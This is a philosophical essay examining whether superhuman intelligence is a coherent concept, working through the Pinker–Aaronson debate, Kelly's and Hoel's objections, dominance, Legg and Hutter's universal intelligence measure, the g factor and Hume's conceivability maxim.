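# Is superhuman intelligence a coherent concept? The objection from unimaginable capabilities and the comparison with miracles

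## The objection, and three things "incoherent" can mean

Superintelligence, or superhuman intelligence, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word usually refers to a hypothetical machine, and much of the debate is about when such a machine might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Some critics object to the concept itself. They argue that if people can imagine what a superintelligence would be able to do, its abilities are only more of what people and machines already do, and if people cannot imagine it, believing in superintelligence is no better than believing in miracles. The strength of this argument depends on what "superintelligence" means and on what a critic means by calling it incoherent.

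### Three accounts of superintelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gave the first well-known definition of superhuman intelligence. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with humans and does not describe how the machine would work. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

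In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought the prisoner would talk his way out within a few years of his own time. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight, but the result might be different if the mind were rewired first.

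In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is the definition given at the start, and later papers tend to repeat it, among them *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

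- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, by Bostrom's reckoning, a mind would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any present system. Bostrom's example is a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton, that planet has 700,000 Newtons alive at once.
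- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

The first two forms are easy to describe because they multiply something familiar. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. Bostrom conceded that quality is a murky notion and suggested two ways to understand it. The first is to compare people with other animals. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins. The second is to consider the narrow deficits that some people have. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but may be normal in most other respects, which suggests that ordinary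 minds have special talents in addition to general processing power. There may then be further talents that no human being has.

Some readers doubt that quality is a separate form of superintelligence. A contributor to *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion thread on the same chapter, noted that a person with enough time can carry out any computation by hand, and asked whether a quality superintelligence would differ from a very fast human. Bostrom answers that a calculation that would take someone a billion years with pencil and paper is, in practice, beyond that person.

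The objection from unimaginable capabilities applies mainly to quality superintelligence. A faster scientist or a larger research institute is easy to imagine, and a critic can grant both while denying that either is a new kind of intelligence. But advocates of quality superintelligence describe it partly by what people cannot do or grasp. Bostrom wrote that humans may be unable to form an intuitive sense of a superintelligence's aptitudes, and Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". A critic can read these statements as admissions that the word "superintelligence" has no content.

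### The objection step by step

Set out in order, the argument is this:

1. A superhuman capability is either one that people can imagine or one that they cannot.
2. If people can imagine it, it is more of a familiar ability and not a superior intelligence.
3. If people cannot imagine it, nobody can say what it is.
4. A claim about a capability that nobody can specify deserves no more belief than a claim that a miracle has happened.

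So nobody has good reason to believe in superhuman intelligence. A stronger version of the argument has the further premise that what cannot be conceived is impossible, from which it follows that superhuman intelligence is impossible.

The four numbered steps lead only to a conclusion about what we have reason to believe, and something can exist even when nobody has reason to believe in it, as bacteria did for most of human history. To reach a conclusion about what exists, the stronger version needs a principle linking the limits of the human mind to the limits of what is possible.

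The opening premise is a truism if "imagine" keeps a single meaning throughout. Imagining a capability might mean picturing it in use, describing what it would achieve, or knowing how it would work. A medieval navigator could have described a device that shows a ship's position anywhere at sea, even with no idea how to build one. If premise 3 is about knowing how a capability would work, that device counts as unimaginable, even though the navigator has clearly said what it is.

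Premise 2 also contains two claims. The first is that an imaginable capability extends a familiar one, which is true of speed superintelligence by definition. The second is that such a capability would therefore not count as a superior intelligence. This second claim is only about how to use the term, so someone could accept it and still expect machines that do a century of physics in a month.

### Pinker and Aaronson, 2022

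In the summer of 2022, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, debated these questions on Aaronson's blog. The debate began with whether larger models like GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model, would lead to general intelligence. In an essay published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless", though he exempted *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ scores, as a measure of differences between people. He wrote that descriptions of artificial general intelligence are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained. The mystical descriptions amount to a power to know everything and solve any problem.

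That complaint is close to the objection, though Pinker reached it by a different argument. He proposed defining intelligence by mechanism, as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball strategy is clever depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and a strategy that suits professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected AI to produce "just better and better gadgets", not an all-purpose superintelligence.

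Aaronson granted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence, so he gave an example: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, since the historical gap of about ten years would shrink to about three and a half days. He added AI versions of John von Neumann, Ramanujan and Jane Austen, all running at the same speed and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. Aaronson argued that almost anyone would call these machines superintelligent, and that whether they can be built is therefore an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

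Pinker disagreed, replying that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas. He went astray on quantum physics and proposed a world government to remedy the danger of war. A faster machine would give the same advice in seconds. Pinker also doubted that speed helps much. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so multiplying speed by a constant extends the search very little. If a theory is a string of binary digits and a machine tries the strings one by one, a machine a thousand times faster can search strings only about ten digits longer in the same time, because two to the tenth power is 1,024. Success depends on searching the right small part of the space, which Pinker wrote is a matter of the quality of the intelligence. Experiments would slow progress further, since particle accelerators and clinical trials take time to produce data no matter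 how fast the machine is.

Aaronson replied to the point about search that the thought experiment starts with Einstein's talent for looking in the right place and then adds speed. He chose speed to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. If thinking is a kind of computation, a simulated Einstein is possible in principle, and the simulation could be run faster. Ernest Davis, another computer scientist in the discussion, thought this proved less than it seemed to. In his example, a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected atoms and relativity, sped up a thousandfold, would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers.

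Davis's example of the physicist is a version of Vinge's example of the dog, and it limits what Aaronson had shown. The fast Einstein, a speed superintelligence, is a counterexample to the claim that nothing imaginable could be called superintelligent, though it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence of higher quality is coherent. But Pinker's reply also creates a problem for his own position. If discovery depends on the quality of an intelligence as well as its speed, then minds differ in quality, at least within science, and it makes sense to ask whether some mind could surpass Einstein's in quality.

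In the second round of the debate, on 21 July, Aaronson (2022) published a further note by Pinker in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. In it, Pinker explained what he meant by "incoherent". He wrote that people can define "superintelligence", just as they can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and could even recognise one if they saw it, but that this does not make it "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable".

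Pinker also compared superhuman intelligence to Superman. Anyone can recognize Superman and list his powers, such as flight, X-ray vision and super-speed. Pinker argued that this doesn't mean the powers come from an advanced physiology called "superpower", or that athletes could attain it by taking more steroids. Some machines fly and others see with X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the concept of "superpower" doesn't help explain any of them. His objection is that Superman is "defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things work".

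Aaronson answered that by "coherent" he meant roughly "we could recognize it if we saw it". By that test a miracle and a perpetual motion machine are both coherent, although presumably neither can exist, while a square circle is not. He had understood Pinker to be saying that people could not recognize a superintelligence, so he saw Pinker's new position as a big departure. His example of a superintelligence was something that surpassed von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. If Pinker accepted that people would recognize such a thing, their disagreement was about whether it could be built.

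Pinker rejected the test. He compared it to the standard of Potter Stewart, the US Supreme Court judge who declined to define hard-core pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. Pinker objected that such a standard combines the subjective with the hypothetical. By the same standard, he argued, he could claim that he would recognise a square circle, because it would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. He repeated his view that superintelligence is incoherent in the way Superman's powers are, because it corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is a projection of "our own unconstrained imagination".

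Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult sums. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one "superpower" could lie behind them all. His question is reasonable, yet the general-purpose computer exists. Aaronson also noted that people imagined computers and nuclear bombs before either existed.

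The example of the nineteenth-century sceptic is a good answer to the Superman comparison, where Pinker objected to bundling unrelated powers together. One machine can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program, and the sceptic's mistake was to assume that no such discovery would be made. Powers that look unrelated can therefore share a single mechanism, but the example doesn't settle whether the powers people ascribe to superintelligence do.

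### Consistent, recognisable, realisable

Pinker and Aaronson were using one word for several things. It helps to have a word for each. A concept is consistent if it contains no contradiction, which is the least that "coherent" can mean. It is recognisable if people could tell an instance if they met one. It is realisable if the laws of nature and the available resources permit an instance, which is the most that "coherent" can mean. The examples from the exchange come out like this:

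| Example | Consistent | Recognisable | Realisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square circle | No | Disputed | No |
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | Yes | No, by the laws of thermodynamics |
| Miracle | Yes, on the ordinary understanding | Yes | No, since it violates a law of nature |
| Superman | Yes | Yes | Some powers separately, by machine; not as one physiology |
| General-purpose computer, as imagined in the nineteenth century | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not with the means of the time |

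The square circle differs from the other examples. In ordinary geometry, the corner of a square is farther from the centre than the midpoint of a side, by a factor of the square root of two, so the points of a square cannot all be equally distant from the centre. No discovery in physics could change this. Aaronson noted that a person could satisfy the request by redefining distance. If distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical displacements, the points at distance one from the centre form a diamond, which is a square. Aaronson thought the request deserves to be called incoherent until the person who made it has said whether that will do. He also conceded that one might call the concept perfectly clear but impossible to satisfy. Pinker knows exactly which marks he would look for, and he also knows that nothing could have them all. The table therefore has "disputed" under recognisable.

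Nobody in the exchange produced a contradiction of this sort in "superintelligence". The other examples are impossible for other reasons, or not impossible at all. A perpetual motion machine conflicts with some of the best-tested laws in physics, and a miracle conflicts with a law of nature by definition. Pinker cited no law that a superintelligence would break. Aaronson saw no reason of "physics or logic" why one could not exist, and considered it a contingent question of technology and biology. The comparison with Superman therefore fits Pinker's case best, and it supports a doubt about mechanisms, not a proof of impossibility.

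*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) separates definition from existence in set notation. The paper takes over Good's definition, counts a machine as superintelligent if it far surpasses every human being in every intellectual domain, and writes

SIM = { M : M is a superintelligent machine }.

It then asks whether SIM has any members. Following Bostrom, it answers "almost surely", and adds that a sceptic will find the opposite view harder to defend as machines overtake people in more and more domains. Defining the set establishes very little, because a set of square circles can also be defined in one line and is empty. The definition of SIM is also only as precise as the phrase "far surpasses", which is as vague in set notation as it was when Good used it.

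Pinker's considered claim, then, concerns realisability. He accepted that people can define superintelligence and at first that they would know it if they saw it, though he later came to doubt this recognition test. But he denied that anything in the world fits the definition. Even this denial is milder than the word "incoherent" suggests, because he wrote only that people will "almost certainly" never meet a real Superman, which is an estimate of probability. In his last contribution he compared machines that surpass people at everything with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that forecasters promised in the 1960s. Nobody has one, he said, and almost certainly nobody ever will. Physics does not forbid such a vacuum cleaner, but it would be formidably difficult to make and of doubtful benefit. Driving a car had already proved far harder to automate than he had expected, and a machine that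 surpassed people at everything would have to master a great many tasks like driving.

Aaronson thought that much of this depended on timescale. His nineteenth-century sceptic could rightly have warned the computer's designers that every one of its functions would be difficult, but that difficulty would not have proved that the device made no sense. This seems correct. Costs and incentives can keep a machine from being built for a century or forever, but they don't affect whether anyone can say what it would be.

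It also means that Pinker's argument doesn't support the numbered objection, although his comparisons with miracles and perpetual motion machines often resemble it. Premise 3 holds that nobody can say what an unimaginable capability is, but Superman's powers are easy to imagine, and Pinker complains that people imagine them too freely. Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, likewise calls the idea of a superhuman AI takeover "akin to a religious belief" because its assumptions lack evidence, which is also a claim about the world.

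A better way to defend premise 3 is to challenge Aaronson's recognition test. Aaronson assumed that people could recognise any behaviour that can physically occur. This is plausible for a fast Einstein, whose papers physicists could read, but less clear for a mind as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the average person. People might observe such a mind's behaviour without recognising the intelligence in it, as an ape can watch someone read and see only that they are sitting still. James Cross, a commenter on Aaronson's post, suggested that people faced with such a mind might be like apes trying to follow human speech, catching only a little of it.

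## Whether "more intelligent than any human" is a definite comparison

According to premise 2 of the objection, a capability that people can imagine is only more of a familiar one, and so is not a superior intelligence. Calling an intelligence superior assumes that one intelligence can rank above another, which some critics deny. If they are right, "more intelligent than any human" would have no definite meaning, whatever machines turned out to do.

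The writer Kevin Kelly argued for this view in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He blamed the confusion on graphs like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which shows intelligence as a single line from small animals up to geniuses, like loudness in decibels. It is easy to imagine extending such a line past the geniuses.

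Kelly compared a single scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish on a low rung and people at the top. Every living species has about three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so in his view a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He argued that if intelligence were a single scale, it should be possible to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla on it, but that nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent than a person in other ways. He expected machines, too, to be ahead of people in many dimensions and behind in others, which would make them "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

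Yet Kelly also predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He pointed out that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. His prediction has a definite meaning, because a machine that did everything people do better than they do would prove it false. This contradicts his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since nobody can predict that machines will fall short of a meaningless standard. He conceded at the end that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence, but his prediction makes sense without one.

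### Dominance

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. To apply this test, a judge only has to compare the two systems on each task separately, without deciding how much each task matters.

Suppose there are three tasks, and a higher score is better. The first row of the table gives the best score any person achieves on each task, so its scores may come from three different people. The last two columns give weighted averages.

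| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7.00 | 5.12 |
| Machine A | 20 | 12 | 6 | 12.67 | 6.40 |
| Machine B | 20 | 30 | 4 | 18.00 | 4.84 |

Machine A dominates the best human, leading by 11, 5 and 1 on the three tasks. Its weighted average is therefore higher whatever the weights, provided that none is negative and at least one is above zero. A still comes out ahead if a critic thinks that only the third task measures intelligence.

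Machine B leads the human by 11 and 23 on the first two tasks and trails by 1 on the third. Under equal weights it beats both the human and A, but when the third task has 96 per cent of the weight, B drops below the human. Kelly's argument applies to machines like B, because the ranking depends on the weights and there may be no fact about which weights are correct. But B loses to the human only if the third task counts for more than eleven times as much as the other two together. That weighting would need defending, though someone could defend it if the third task were, say, knowing right from wrong.

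Neither machine dominates the other, so we can't rank all three competitors without choosing weights. A still ranks above the human. Kelly's animal examples show that in many pairs of minds, as with A and B, neither dominates the other, but it doesn't follow that this is true of every pair.

Machine A has no mysterious powers, yet it does three familiar tasks better than anyone alive. Premise 2 is therefore false, unless a critic reserves the phrase "superior intelligence" for something else.

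Dominance has two weaknesses as a definition of superintelligence. It ignores the size of a lead, so a machine that scored 5.01 on the third task would dominate the human just as A does, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a machine to exceed people greatly. One loss also prevents dominance, even if the machine wins at a thousand other tasks. A single number for overall intelligence would avoid both problems, if there were a good way to calculate one.

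### Legg and Hutter's measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't mention reasoning, planning or learning. Legg and Hutter treated intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allowed that capacities humans lack might also produce it.

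In their framework, an agent acts, and an environment responds with an observation and a reward. The reward tells the agent how well it is doing, which avoids having to explain the goal in words that a dog or a simple program would not understand. The intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with the restriction that the total reward is bounded. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains that this bound makes it possible to compare performances that may go on for ever.
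- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. It is an expected value because chance may play a part in what the environment does.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in binary digits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra digit, so an environment that needs a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 digits has a weight of about one in a million.

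An agent therefore earns most of its score in simple environments. The usual set-up also requires that no program be the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one. Total reward is also limited to one, so Υ lies between zero and one.

Nobody can calculate this number, because no program can calculate K in every case. If one could, a short program could search the environments one at a time for one with a complexity above a million digits, and generate it. That program might be only a few thousand digits long, yet it would generate an environment that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accordingly describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. But a number can be definite even when nobody can calculate it, so the measure still has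 a definite meaning, though its use is limited.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. The same environment may need a short program on one computer and a long one on another. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so for any two computers the difference in length never exceeds a fixed number of digits. But a difference of 100 digits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalled a result he had proved in 2009: for any environment, even noughts and crosses, there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. On such a machine, a one-digit program generates the chosen environment and every other program needs a long preamble.

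Legg and Hutter suggested using the reference machine with the fewest internal states, which would exclude tricks of this kind. This convention is sensible, but someone still has to choose it. Separately, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the formula for giving very high weight to the simplest problems.

So Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't avoid Kelly's problem about weights, because the rule it uses to choose them depends on the reference machine. An agent that dominated another across E would score higher on any reference machine, since every weight is above zero, but no agent does. For any two agents that differ, some environment in E rewards the second agent's action at the first point where they would act differently, and gives the first agent nothing from then on. One agent can therefore dominate another only over a narrower set of problems.

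### What would explode in an intelligence explosion

Good's "intelligence explosion" assumes that some quantity could grow without limit, or at least very fast. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what that quantity would be. He imagined a society of simulated minds whose computing power keeps increasing. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the minds notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. Eventually they may not recognize it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If the extra power goes into adding more minds, no individual gets cleverer, though the society as a whole might. In each case, the explosion may be in speed or population rather than intelligence.

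Hutter's own measure also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that draws the best possible inferences from its experience and always takes the best action. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so a real machine could only approach its score. Hutter illustrated this with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a child could easily learn a perfect strategy, and no machine, however fast, could then behave more intelligently than that child. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end is hopeless in practice, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching it.

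An intelligence score capped at one can't rise indefinitely, but rescaling can make it appear to. If *I* is a program's score on the original scale, 1/(1 − *I*) grows without limit as *I* approaches one, so scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter found the original scale more plausible because a gain of 0.001 seems tiny wherever it occurs, but he also noted that a tiny advantage can be decisive, as a split second can be in a race. This rescaling never changes who is ahead, so it preserves dominance, but it can turn a small lead into a huge one. "Greatly exceeds" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the unit, such as games won or years of research saved.

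People might already be at or near the maximum intelligence, as Kelly suggested five years later. Hutter could not rule this out, but he doubted it. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that aren't only a matter of speed, and he knew of no good argument that the series ends with us.

### No free lunch

Some critics accept that the comparison has a meaning but argue that no machine could win it across the board. They appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. In its basic form, the theorem is about search. Let X be a finite set of candidate solutions and Y a finite set of scores, and let a problem be any function *f* that gives each candidate a score. An algorithm examines candidates one by one, never the same one twice, and may use the scores so far to choose the next. Then, for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any number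 *m* of candidates examined and any sequence *d* of *m* scores,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summed over every function *f* from X to Y.

If every possible problem counts equally, any given sequence of scores is equally common for every algorithm, so no algorithm does better on average than random guessing.

For example, three boxes stand in a row, and each may or may not hold a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. Two searchers each open the boxes one at a time and stop at the first coin. One goes left, middle, right, and the other goes middle, left, right. Over the eight arrangements, each searcher opens 14 boxes in total. Neither can do better because every combination occurs, so opening one box gives no information about the others.

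Now suppose that the middle box holds a coin whenever any box does, which leaves only five arrangements. Across all five, the searcher who starts in the middle opens seven boxes and the other opens nine. Starting in the middle also never takes more openings in any single arrangement, so in this world it dominates the other method.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the theorem against superintelligence in an essay on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He acknowledged that it covers every possible problem, however unlikely, so he relied on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a brain or a network to one job makes it worse at others. He asked readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to be tougher than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argued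 that such an organism, like a superintelligence, can be defined without contradiction but can't exist, which is a different objection from the one Kelly made in calling the concept "meaningless".

The superorganism must beat the best specialist in every environment, which is a much harder test than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which only requires a machine to beat people. Kelly also substituted the harder test when he wrote that a "do everything" mind can't match specialised agents. Suppose three specialist machines each score 40 on a different task in the table and 1 on the other two. Each beats Machine A at its own speciality, but A still dominates the best human.

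A reader who commented on Hoel's essay also argued that the theorem doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a boundary where any gain in one ability requires some loss in another. But an algorithm can be useless at everything, and a system well short of the boundary can improve in every respect at once. The reader compared this with the speed of light, which limits all machines but still allows very fast ones. To rule out superintelligence, Hoel would have to show that people are already near the boundary, and the theorem doesn't establish how close they are.

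*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and Hoel, gives reasons to think that people are a long way from it. A human brain has to run on little energy, shed its heat and fit through the birth canal. Its neurons are close to the size below which random misfiring would disrupt them. Aaronson made much the same argument to Pinker, adding that evolution didn't shape the brain for algebraic number theory. Machines need not share these biological limits, but they have their own, and nobody knows how far above human ability those are.

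The blog post also answers the superorganism example by pointing out that human civilisation comes fairly close to being one. Tardigrades can survive disasters that people can't, but people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, and tardigrades can't do the same to people. Civilisation is a collective and not a single organism, so it doesn't refute Hoel outright, but it does show how far general ability can go in the world as it is.

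Hoel's other evidence came from AI. At the time, networks trained for one task did badly at others. In a study by the games researcher Julian Togelius, no program did well across a range of computer games. Hoel conceded in a later note to the essay that single systems had since become very good at many tasks, and said he now expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

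### Whether *g* extends beyond the human range

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. We would expect the opposite if every mental skill came at the expense of another. Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. Statisticians extract such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

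Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, used *g* against Pinker. In Aaronson's summary, she argued that Pinker himself had defended the validity of *g*, which shows up in nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. It would therefore be reasonable, she argued, to suppose that *g* measures something real that would still make sense well above the highest level yet seen in a human.

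Pinker replied that *g* describes differences between people within the narrow human range. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have good suspension and sound systems too, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody designs a better car by imagining one with an enormous rating. He added that if superintelligence meant extremely high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. He thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

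In people, a good memory for digits is a sign of other abilities because it tends to come with them, but the digit-recall program has no other abilities. The correlations that justify summing up a person in one number need not hold for a machine with a different design.

Whether *g* could be extended even for human-like minds depends on what causes it. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Constantin's argument depends on something like psychological *g*. The statistician Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of these processes. If Thomson was right, there is no single quantity to increase, although a mind could still improve on the human one by having better processes.

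Pinker's other comparison, with the pentathlon, helps him less. An overall pentathlon score doesn't explain how bodies work either, but an athlete who beat every past champion in all five events would be the best pentathlete under any scoring system. Aaronson's claim that a machine could surpass von Neumann doesn't depend on extrapolating *g*, because it could mean that the machine would surpass him in every intellectual ability.

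Researchers have since looked for a general factor among machines, treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), put the figure at 65.6 per cent. Krakauer got 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of that is because newer models are better at everything, and when he removed the trend over time, 77 per cent remained.

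Krakauer also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. He took this to mean that machine abilities are starting to vary along more dimensions. But the later group contained only four models, and he called the results provisional.

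His other evidence for specialisation is harder to interpret. When he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of that follows from the method. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, so the scores left after removing it must sum to nearly zero, and five quantities that sum to zero and vary about equally have an average correlation of −0.25.

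None of these figures puts machines and people on one scale. A factor found among models describes only those models, which learn from overlapping data and come from companies that try to do well on the benchmarks. It does indicate how much the choice of weights matters within the group, because most choices give roughly the same ranking when scores rise and fall together.

### Strange intelligence and "virtually all domains"

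In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others, and sometimes brilliance with bizarre mistakes in the same area. They therefore call AI "strange" intelligence, in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of humans. An image classifier may outperform people on most pictures and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, one such mistake would show that the classifier was far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that people lack general intelligence.

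Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to list and weight the goals and environments. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, would give a very different figure. People aren't a neutral standard either, because we can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most places in the universe would quickly kill us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the progression from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They think a machine is much more likely to far surpass people in many areas while keeping some weaknesses than to surpass them in virtually all areas.

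This is a good argument against a single scale, but not against dominance, which needs no weights. It applies most directly to the phrase "virtually all domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition. That definition is less fragile than dominance because it doesn't require a machine to win everywhere. But "virtually all" requires counting domains, and the count depends on how people divide them up.

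The proportion of domains in which a machine beats humans depends on how the domains are divided. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) plots an imaginary superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains, which sounds like virtually all, beside a "savant" that beats them in only two. Suppose the superintelligence's three remaining domains are vision, movement and conversation, and someone divides each into ten skills. The same machine, with the same abilities, now beats humans in 17 of 47 domains.

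The words "of interest" help with this because they make the list depend on what people care about. We can also fix the list before testing any machine. It might include every science taught at universities, every branch of engineering, law, medicine and military planning. A machine that did better than the best specialists in all of these would dominate people over that list, however anyone weighted the subjects. If the same machine couldn't catch a ball, people could disagree about whether it was a superintelligence, but they would be disagreeing about whether catching a ball belongs on the list.

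## Whether failing to imagine a thing is a reason to think it impossible

A fixed list of sciences and professions gives "more intelligent than any human" a definite meaning, but only for abilities that people can already name. Advocates of superintelligence also expect abilities that nobody can now imagine. The stronger version of the objection rules these out by adding the premise that what people cannot conceive is impossible. This premise resembles the old and respectable principle that what people can conceive is possible, but it is the inverse of that principle.

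### Hume's maxim and its converse

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume described it as an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". We can form the idea of a golden mountain, so a golden mountain could exist. By this maxim, everything conceivable is possible. The objection depends on the converse, that everything possible is conceivable, since otherwise something could be possible even though we can't conceive it.

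The maxim that whatever is conceivable is possible doesn't imply that whatever is inconceivable is impossible. Suppose that ten things are possible, and that someone with a limited imagination can conceive of four of them and nothing else. Everything she can conceive of is possible, but so are six things she can't conceive of. Murphy similarly argues in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability* that even if conceiving of something is a reliable sign that it is possible, it doesn't follow that failing to conceive of it is a reliable sign that it is impossible.

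Hume wrote that we can form the idea of a golden mountain and so conclude that one could exist. He then wrote that we can form no idea of a mountain without a valley and therefore regard it as impossible, without noting that this is a different inference. The second example is persuasive because we can see the contradiction. A mountain rises above the land around it, so that land must be lower. Nobody has found a comparable contradiction in the idea of an ability that people can't imagine.

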